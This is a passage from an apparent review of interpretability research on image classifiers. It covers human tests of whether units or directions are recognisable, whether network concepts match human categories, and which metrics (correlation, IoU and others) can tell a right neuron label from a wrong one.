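The method of choosing patches may have favoured components over single units. The distance to a point depends on all the activations in the layer, and a single unit contributes very little to it. The patches for a unit may therefore have matched on almost everything except that unit's activation. Participants could also succeed without recognising a concept, for instance if the patches went from dark to bright.

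Principal components are a doubtful choice for naming concepts because they must be at right angles to each other. Concepts that often occur together may have directions that are not at right angles, as the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" do.

### Choosing the matching image

A more direct test is whether people can recognise what a unit or direction responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a task in which participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They also see two new photographs and choose the one that strongly activates the unit.

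Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as much as possible, help people understand GoogLeNet. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with these images and 92% with ordinary photographs, which were meant only as a baseline. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve accuracy, and newer designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two new photographs produced less extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only single units, so their results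 could reflect how networks distribute concepts across units as much as whether people can recognise the concepts.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the task to compare units with directions. They took 80 units from a ResNet50 and 80 from a VGG16, across many layers, and found a matching direction for each unit.

1. Find the 300 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most.
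2. Run CRAFT on the activations of the unit's whole layer for those photographs, which gives a dictionary of ten directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Take 2,900 photographs, consisting of the 2,500 that activate the unit most and the 400 that activate it least, and rank them by the chosen direction.

Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each unit and direction. Units and directions did not differ significantly in the ResNet50, and directions mattered slightly more in the VGG16. The networks therefore did not ignore the directions, so that cannot explain why the directions were easier to recognise.

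In the three experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 responses, an average of 35 each. Each participant saw only units or only directions. The published accuracies come from the 392 participants who completed the experiments successfully.

### Solving the task by category

The original task has a flaw that Colin and colleagues call a semantic confound. In one trial, the images that barely activated the unit were of monkeys, so a participant could answer correctly by rejecting the monkey, without knowing what the unit did respond to. Similarly, a unit for fish scales responds most to fish and perhaps least to dogs, so someone who only tells fish from dogs will get the right answer.

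In their second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore matched the categories on the two sides of the screen. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the nine strongly activating images and searched the 400 least activating images for nine with the same labels. When they found too few, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. This worked for all but one unit, which they left out.

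| Network | Categories matched? | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 percentage points, and directions did significantly better in all three experiments. Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the raw figures understate the advantage. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in 52% of trials at 76.2% accuracy and in 70% at 85.1%.

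Matching the categories increased the advantage of directions in the ResNet50 from 4.7 percentage points to 8.9, so the confound had not created that advantage. But after looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues thought that matching had only partly removed the confound.

Some of the advantage of directions over units in this comparison may come from choosing narrower concepts rather than from separating unrelated ones. Suppose a unit responds to wheels of every kind, and the most common pattern in its top 300 photographs is car wheels seen from the side. The images for a direction matching that pattern would be more uniform than the unit's, so participants would find the direction easier, even though the unit is not polysemantic. Colin and colleagues also fitted each dictionary to the photographs that activate one unit, and left dictionaries for a whole layer to future work.

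They report that the advantage of directions grows in deeper layers, but the evidence is weaker. Accuracy for directions rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in the ResNet50 and 0.38 in the VGG16. The correlations for units were 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. These results do not establish that the correlations for units and directions differ. A standard test of the difference, which treats the two sets of scores as independent, gives p-values of about 0.09 for the ResNet50 and 0.34 for the VGG16.

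### Why the ranking of two networks changes

With single units, participants did about equally well on the two networks (76.2% for the ResNet50 and 77.1% for the VGG16). With directions, they did significantly better on the ResNet50 (85.1%) than on the VGG16 (81.5%). In an automated version of the task from 2024, which also used single units, the VGG16 had scored higher.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the ResNet50 spreads its concepts over more units, so testing the units separately makes it look harder to interpret than it is. To check, they measured how closely each direction d lines up with a single unit:

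alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of units in the layer, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights, which are never negative in CRAFT, and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. A direction that uses only one unit scores 1, and a direction with equal weights on every unit scores 0. In a layer of four units, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) scores (2 − 2/1.41)/1, or about 0.59.

The average score was 0.40 for the ResNet50 and 0.45 for the VGG16, a small but statistically significant difference. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. Both networks are therefore far from having one unit per concept, at least as CRAFT divides up their activations.

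Lower alignment is consistent with more superposition in the ResNet50 but does not prove it, since concepts can be spread over many units even when there are enough units for all of them. The abstract of the published paper describes the representations only as "potentially more superposed". With only two networks, other differences between them can't be ruled out as the cause either. Still, the result casts doubt on the earlier comparison of nine networks, because newer networks might have concepts as recognisable as GoogLeNet's but spread over more units.

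The case against units is not settled, especially outside image classifiers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that units in a language model's fully connected layers are as sparse a basis as SAE elements, so describing the model's computation with units need not take more parts than describing it with an SAE. Sparsity is different from the property Colin and colleagues measured, because a computation could use only a few units that people still find hard to recognise.

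### Concepts that need more than one direction

Even when a layer represents a concept linearly, describing the concept may take two directions, one that encodes it and one that decodes it. In the example with two units, wheels produce the activations (1, 0), but the next layer detects wheels with the weights (1, −1). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) argues that a full description of a concept in an image network requires both directions. The two formulas for the "striped" CAV differed in the same way.

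Other concepts may not correspond to a direction, as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example of striped and plain animals at the corners of a square. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, describe a concept by which units are on (above zero) and which are off. They start from one image and find the five to ten images with the most similar on-off patterns. They then pick about a dozen units whose states best distinguish this group from all other images. Any image with the same states in those units belongs to the concept.

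One test applied the method to networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, and checked whether the images it grouped together shared a breed. In a VGG19, 35.1% of the images in a group showed the same breed as the starting image, compared with 31.4% for a concept activation vector (CAV) fitted to the same similar images. Both are far above chance, since the collection has 37 breeds. In two other networks, the method's advantage was about two percentage points.

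These differences are small, and the method of choosing similar images mattered more. When Chang and colleagues chose the images by ordinary distance between activations instead of on-off patterns, the VGG19 figures fell to 24.1% for their method and 20.7% for the CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar's curved regions scored only 2.2% even with images chosen by on-off patterns, but they were designed for hundreds of examples rather than ten. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that representing breeds requires something other than a direction.

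There is stronger evidence that a network can have several directions for what people consider one concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) studied 46 image networks, including ordinary classifiers and models trained on images with captions. One of its ten concepts was the change from two to three, which the researchers showed with handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres, and measured in the final activations.

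1. Within one kind of picture, such as fingers, pair each image of two with an image of three, keeping the activations in each pair as similar as possible.
2. Subtract the activations for two from those for three in each pair.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average of the other pairs' differences.
4. Repeat the comparison across kinds, for example by comparing the average difference for fingers with the differences for digits.
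5. Check whether the similarities are higher than for randomly paired images.

Across all networks and concepts, 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture found a consistent direction, but only 52.2% of tests across kinds did. In a vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier, the similarities for "two to three" were between 0.45 and 0.59 within each kind. Across kinds, none was above 0.05, and 8 of the 12 comparisons were indistinguishable from random pairs. In CLIP, all 12 were distinguishable from random pairs, although the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29.

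The results also depended on the concept. The change from dog to horse had a shared direction in 99.3% of tests across photographs, sketches and other styles, while the change from dry to wet had one in only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that a horse keeps its shape from photograph to sketch, whereas three fingers and the digit 3 share no obvious visual feature. Some failures may reflect a lack of data, since concepts such as "wet" had just 30 images for each side of a comparison. The test was also stricter for concepts with more kinds of picture.

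A single probe can still detect a concept that has a separate direction for each kind of picture and no common one. If "three" has four such directions at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so a probe trained on all four kinds could detect "three" fairly well. A CAV trained on one kind is less likely to work on the others. In the same classifier, Sonthalia and colleagues found that the direction for the change from clean to dirty in kitchens did not carry over to carpets, so a "dirty" CAV trained on photographs of kitchens would probably miss a dirty carpet.

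## Must a classifier's categories be ones that people already have?

If a direction for "dirty" works for kitchens but not for carpets, the network may distinguish dirty kitchens from clean ones and have no general category of dirt, rather than having a poor copy of the human category. Nearly every method described so far gives its result as a word or phrase that people already use, which helps only if one fits the distinction the network makes.

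### Four ways a name can fit or miss

A network sometimes learns a category that people already have a name for without being taught it. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) studied a VGG-19 trained on the narrow classes of ImageNet, such as "husky" and "Persian cat". They grouped these classes into wider categories that the network had never received as labels, such as "mammal", and trained a linear probe for each on activations in a late layer. Most of the probes responded only to objects of the right kind, and the network's activations separated mammals from other things.

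In other cases the category is wider or narrower than the word for it. Dirty kitchens are a narrower category than dirty things. In the VGG-19, one unit contributed more than any other to detecting animals, vertebrates, mammals and carnivores, so none of these names quite fits it. The probe for "bird" also responded to car wheels because the two concepts share units, and people have no word for birds and wheels together.

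A feature may also merely accompany the human category. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a ResNet-50 a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a swan. In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always appears on an elephant, so a direction for the skin is easy to mistake for a direction for the animal.

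Finally, people may not perceive the feature at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers can learn useful patterns from pixel changes that people barely notice.

We often can't tell from ordinary photographs which category a unit detects. For example, a unit for elephants and a unit for elephant skin respond to the same pictures, so telling them apart requires finding or making a picture that shows the skin without the elephant.

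### Why networks and people might agree

People choose the classes, take most of the photographs and write the labels, so a classifier trained on them has some reason to make the same distinctions people do. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more general reason. They argue that as a network is trained for more tasks, fewer representations can solve them all, so such networks have less room to differ. They also expect larger networks to find the best solution more often, and training to favour simple solutions. They conclude that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

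Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that performed well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures nearest to it in the image network and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Random neighbours among the 1,024 pairs would score about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement plus noise or a large remaining difference.

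Two networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. The language models are indirect evidence about people, since people wrote the text they were trained on. Huh and colleagues also made a direct comparison with human perception. They derived one arrangement of colours from how often the colours occur near each other in pictures, and another from language models. Both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

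Later work has questioned how far the convergence goes. Wide networks score higher by chance on some measures, and deep ones have more pairs of layers to choose the best score from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and scoring the networks again. After they corrected for chance, measures of the overall arrangement largely stopped rising with network size, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the trend may have disappeared because the correction was applied to the best pair of layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend stayed positive, so they consider global convergence an open question.

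The more useful result for naming concepts is that models agree less on fine distinctions than on broad ones. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with 15 million pictures to choose from instead of 1,024, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the ten nearest pictures are much closer to the original, so the test measures agreement on finer distinctions. An image network might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. When the paper counted the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable.

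Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two image networks, kept agreeing as the collection grew, so models can still agree at a finer scale. The results suggest that broad names such as "car" are fairly safe, but that a network may not divide cars into the types people describe in words.

A classifier may match people less well than these general-purpose models do. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet images. They also limit their argument to systems that must do many tasks, because a system with one purpose may do well by using shortcuts.

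### Useful patterns that people do not notice

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives the clearest reason to doubt that every category has a human name. They treat a feature f as any number computed from an image, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

so that its sign tends to agree with the class. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst small change δ that an opponent could make to each image:

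average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

If a feature's average is 0.5 on ordinary images but −0.2 after the worst changes, it is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, because it is based only on how well they predict the label.

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled.

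1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier outputs "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned from the visible animals would call the dogs in the test set "cat" and get them wrong. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% when the new labels were random instead of following a rule, and 95.3% with normal training. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because a little information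 about the visible features can leak into the labels.

The result also weakens the argument from agreement between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by alterations made for the original network, which suggests that the networks share features that people don't notice. Two networks may therefore agree because both have found a pattern that has no human name.

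The definition, however, concerns how fragile a feature is, not whether people could understand it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns tied to meaningful ones, while others respond to accidents of the dataset. The first kind might be easier to interpret than the alterations suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some alterations exploit a blind spot in one network's weights and involve no useful feature, which Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for. Neither point explains away the 43.7%, because a second network would not learn to recognise dogs from a blind spot in the first.

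Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as the classifier relies on such features. That is too strong if it means that every human name is wrong, since a classifier can use both fur and a pattern nobody notices. But a list of correct human names may still be incomplete.

### Texture, shape and a disputed test

The cat with elephant skin was one of 1,280 pictures in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People and networks sorted them into 16 categories, and Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched one of the two objects:

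shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People classified images by shape rather than texture 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 17.2% for a VGG-16. A ResNet-50 reached 81% after training on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data.

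*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found three flaws in this test. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline from the second object. It also filled the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already shown that a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion as the background was faded from white towards the texture.

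Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people and several networks classified the same photographs. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using large pieces to break up the whole outline and small ones to break up the parts as well. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

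| | Texture smoothed | Small pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | 62% |
| People | – | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when large pieces of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and that better training reduces this reliance.

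The comparison between the columns is uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling small pieces left about 18% of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have reduced the network's accuracy by more than 20%, although it would also have blurred the outlines. Tests on more natural pictures also provide evidence that classifiers rely on texture. *3DB* (2021), a tool for testing classifiers on computer-generated scenes, put animal skins on three-dimensional objects and found that a ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures it had previously classified correctly fell by 90–95%.

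Whichever account is right, textures and parts both have names. A unit that responds to elephant skin is more accurately described as "elephant skin" than as "elephant". This evidence shows that the obvious name is often wrong, but the experiment with mislabelled images suggests that sometimes there may be no name at all.

### Training a network to agree with people

The match also depends on how people train the network. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used an odd-one-out task, in which people or networks are given three images and pick the one that fits least. They retrained several image networks on AligNet, a large set of similarity judgements generated by a teacher network in place of people, then compared the networks with people on triplets at three levels of abstraction.

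In the 2024 preprint of the same study, the retrained networks matched people's answers 65.7% to 68.6% of the time on one set of triplets, where people agreed with each other 61.92% of the time. The best network had nearly doubled its score, so it must have started at about 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. On an easier set, where people agreed with each other 89.21% of the time, the retrained networks reached 93% to 94%. A network can exceed human agreement if it predicts the typical answer better than one person predicts another's.

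The large improvement shows that a capable network doesn't necessarily group things as people do, and that retraining can reduce the difference. Retraining is a good option for someone who can still change the network, but it doesn't help name the original network's units. Networks that agree with people about which images are similar may also still have units that match no human category.

### What to do when no name fits

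One option is to use only human vocabulary, as methods that match units to labels do. Explanations are for people, and ordinary words let people check them. A doctor who reads that a classifier relies on aneurysms can look for them in the photograph and object if there are none. People can still describe a category that has no one-word name, though the description may be long.

The usual reply is that a list of human concepts limits what anyone can find. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) point out that "stripes" is an obvious concept to test for zebras, but that in most applications people can't guess which concepts to test. The listed concepts may also be harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

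Other researchers prefer to find a network's concepts first and name them later. Bhusal and colleagues call it "fundamentally flawed" to assume that a network relies on features that match human ones, such as a rabbit's head. *OPTIMUS-Prime* defines a concept as whatever information activates a unit, whether or not people can interpret it. The method then uses a heatmap to show which parts of the image activate the selected units, without naming those parts.

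Discovering patterns in a classifier's activations only postpones the problem of naming them, because somebody eventually has to say what each pattern is in the words they have. Several sets of patterns may also fit the same activations equally well. Taparia and colleagues observe that methods which cut patterns out of the class's own photographs tend to return a patch of zebra when the useful concept is "stripes".

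Their alternative is to generate pictures of concepts. A program picks one of 20 starting phrases, and an image generator produces two groups of pictures from it. The program then adjusts the generator towards the group with the higher TCAV score and repeats the process. This can produce pictures that nobody would have thought to collect. But the starting phrases are ordinary words that another model used to describe the class, so the search still begins with human vocabulary. The search also favours pictures that raise the TCAV score, and a high score doesn't establish what the direction represents.

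Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machines' concepts. They assume that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks, and they expect that even concepts the two seem to share will differ on close inspection. A new word would make it easy to refer to a machine's concept before anyone fully understands it, and people could combine the word with ones they already know.

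In Hewitt and colleagues' best example, earlier researchers had extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn at least some machine concepts that they had no word for. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the need for new words to grow, because a machine that outperforms people probably uses distinctions that people have not made.

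The researchers tested the idea on Gemma, a language model, by adding a new word to its vocabulary and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them. The researchers then adjusted the numbers representing the new word until using it to describe the desired answer made high-scoring answers more likely. The word therefore stood for what Gemma scored as a good answer. When requests asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's scoring, compared with 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not" good one. The training had not included the negative, so the new word combined with ordinary language, although the difference was modest.

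An image classifier has no vocabulary, so a researcher can't add a new word to it. The researcher could only attach the word to a unit or direction and use example images to teach people what it means, as discovery methods already do. Readers also learn little from an explanation like "the classifier relied on blick" until they know what the made-up word "blick" refers to. If it refers to a pattern that people can't see, examples may never be enough to teach them.

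Language models can at least try to define their new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to describe these words, then tested whether putting each description in a prompt had the same effect as the word itself. Some descriptions that worked included "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that cause similar behaviour in the model. An explanation in plain English can therefore pass this test and still mislead a reader.

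For image classifiers, it seems most practical to find the patterns the classifier uses first, then name them with existing words where those words pass testing. A new word is worth coining when a pattern recurs, affects the classifier's decisions and can be taught to people, as the chess concepts were. Otherwise, "unit 445", shown with its images and the names that failed testing, is more informative than an appealing label.

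### Finding the concept one was looking for

The choice of vocabulary also affects how hard people look for mistakes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence for what one already believes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that interpretability researchers are prone to it because they hope to find recognisable, human-like concepts in networks.

If a researcher hopes to find "striped" and the probe is accurate, the result looks like a discovery, and the researcher has little reason to check whether the probe is detecting grass instead. If the probe fails, the researcher may suspect the images or the layer and try again, which makes an eventual success less meaningful. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false success, five independent attempts have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one.

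Once a unit has a human name, people are less likely to ask further questions about it. In 2017, OpenAI researchers reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that the label was reasonable at first glance, but they would add a small M, for "machine", to the word "sentiment" to remind readers that the unit's category overlaps with the human one and probably differs from it in ways nobody has yet worked out.

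Discovery methods reduce this bias when they search for patterns, but it can return when a person looks at ten images and recognises something familiar. Researchers can guard against it more directly by deciding beforehand what would count against a name. For "elephant", they could require the unit to respond to an elephant shown with another texture and not to respond to a close-up of elephant skin. If the unit fails both tests, "elephant skin" becomes the better hypothesis. The researchers should then try to refute that too, for instance by checking whether the unit also responds to cracked mud.

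## Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one?

To reject "elephant" in favour of "elephant skin", a researcher needs a score that drops when the label is wrong. Among labelling methods, Network Dissection uses IoU, INVERT uses AUC, and Concept Induction counts how many new images activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits the checks from 19 studies into one framework, NeuronEval, and tests which scores can tell a right label from one that is too broad or too narrow.

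### Two lists and a metric

In NeuronEval, every check compares two lists, each with one entry for every image in the probing dataset. The first gives the unit's activation, and the second says whether the concept is present. A metric then turns the two lists into a score. Many metrics first reduce the activations to yes or no, for example by counting the unit as active only on the top 5% of images. Three of them are

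recall = images with both ÷ images where the unit is active

precision = images with both ÷ images with the concept

IoU = images with both ÷ images with either

where "both" means that the unit is active and the concept is present. Correlation uses the full activations. If a is the activation for an image and c is the concept's entry for the same image,

correlation = average of (a − mean a) × (c − mean c) ÷ (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

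In NeuronEval, "recall" means the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, because it treats the activations as the truth and the label as a guess about them. Someone who thinks of the unit as a snow detector would call that share precision, because they treat the human label as the truth and the unit as the guess. A later paper by the same three researchers swaps the two terms, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

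In NeuronEval's terms, asking people whether a name fits a unit's top images measures only recall, while the 80% rule in Concept Induction measures only precision.

### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on only the first three, so the right label is "pet". Two of the three active images show dogs, so the label "dog" has a recall of 2/3. Both dog images activate the unit, so the precision of "dog" is 1.

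| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog", because every dog activates the unit. IoU and correlation both give "pet" the single highest score. Correlation is undefined for "animal", because every image contains an animal and so the concept doesn't vary.

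In many labelling mistakes, the name is either too narrow or too broad. For example, "bird" is too narrow for a unit that responds to both birds and car wheels, and too broad for one that responds only to flying birds.

### Deleting labels and adding them

To test metrics on a larger scale, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with their best labels and made the labels worse on purpose.

1. For the missing-labels test, remove the concept from half of the images that have it, chosen at random. This imitates a name that is too narrow.
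2. For the extra-labels test, add the concept to as many images again, also at random. This imitates a name that is too broad.
3. Scale every metric to run from 0 to 1, and count the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001.

A metric passed if, in both tests, its score fell for more than 90% of real units from eight image and language model set-ups and more than 90% of simulated units that followed a concept perfectly. Of 18 metrics, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 passed. The table shows the results for real units. Its last column comes from a separate test on units whose meaning is known, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.

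| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
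| Correlation, top-and-random images | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

F1 is twice the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where the unit is active plus the number where the concept is present. It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by varying the cut-off for counting a concept as present. Accuracy is the share of images on which the two yes-or-no lists agree. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the entries.

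Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, because adding labels can't remove the concept from an image where the unit is active. Precision fell for about half the units in the missing-labels test, because deleting labels at random removes about the same proportion from its numerator and denominator, so it rises or falls only by chance.

Because real mistakes are not random, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on a vision transformer with WordNet categories, replacing a label with the next broader category or with its largest subcategory. The same five metrics passed. Recall still never fell when the label was too broad, and precision fell for only 44% of units when the label was too narrow.

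### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most of the other metrics fail only when the concept is rare. Suppose that 10 images out of 10,000 contain a concept and that a unit is active on exactly those 10. The right label has an accuracy of 100% and an AUC of 1. If five of the ten images lose their label, the labels still match the unit's activity on 9,995 images, so accuracy falls only to 99.95% and AUC to 0.9998. If ten other images are wrongly given the label instead, accuracy falls to 99.9%. Both metrics include the thousands of images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, and these far outnumber the rest. IoU leaves out the inactive, concept-free images, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 in either case.

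If 1,000 images contained the concept, losing half the labels would lower accuracy by five percentage points, which is easy to detect. But researchers rarely know in advance how often a unit will be active, and SAE elements are active on few inputs by design.

A good metric can fail when it is computed on the wrong images. Checking every image takes a lot of work, so some researchers compute the correlation on a mixture of top images and random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each, correlation failed the extra-labels test. A rare concept seldom appears among 25 random images, so the sample contains few images that would lower the score of a name that is too broad. Chiaburu and colleagues' scores for SAE elements probably have the same weakness, since they also mix top and random images.

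Rare concepts also make scores less certain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score from one probing dataset can be from its value over an unlimited supply of similar images. With 95% confidence, the error for a single label is at most

√(3.69 ÷ 2n)

where n is the effective number of images. For accuracy, n is the whole dataset. For IoU, it is the number of images that activate the unit or contain the concept. For AUC, it is the size of the dataset multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of images with the concept.

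If 10 images out of 10,000 contain the concept, n for AUC is about 10, and the error could be as large as 0.43. If the unit is active on 500 images, the IoU error could be as large as about 0.06. IoU itself can't exceed 10/500, or 0.02, here, so an error of that size would hide the difference between two labels. These are worst-case limits, and they grow when a method chooses among many labels. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, AUC was also much less accurate than IoU for a rare concept.

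### Units whose meaning is known

A good metric should also pick the right label from a list of candidates. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this mostly on output units, each of which stands for one class. They scored every unit against every candidate label and measured how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88, while recall scored 0.67 and Spearman correlation only 0.09. Spearman correlation depends on the rank of every activation, and when a concept is rare, most activations come from images without it.

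This test separates the metrics less clearly than the first two tests do. Precision fails the missing-labels test but scores 0.80 here, close to IoU's 0.81. Correlation may do better than IoU partly because IoU reduces activations to yes or no, which loses information, and no single threshold suits every unit. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ from output units.

Cosine similarity can change when a constant is added to every activation, a flaw that neither set of tests exposed. In a bottleneck model for birds, adding 1 to every activation of the concept units lowered cosine similarity's score for matching units to labels from 0.90 to 0.04. Such a shift changes nothing important, since the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the means, so the shift doesn't affect it.

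Correlation is therefore the best single score, but it shows only which of the available labels fits a unit best. That label may still fit poorly, as even Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums did.

Correlation also requires more labeling than recall, because every image needs a concept label, not just those that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest either sampling more of the active images and correcting for the resulting bias, or using people to measure recall and generated images to measure precision, then combining the two into an F1 score.

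### Generating pictures of the label

Generated images are useful when nobody has collected photographs of a concept. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores a label in three steps.

1. Give the label to an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, and produce a set of pictures.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each picture and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two groups, using AUC or the difference between their mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

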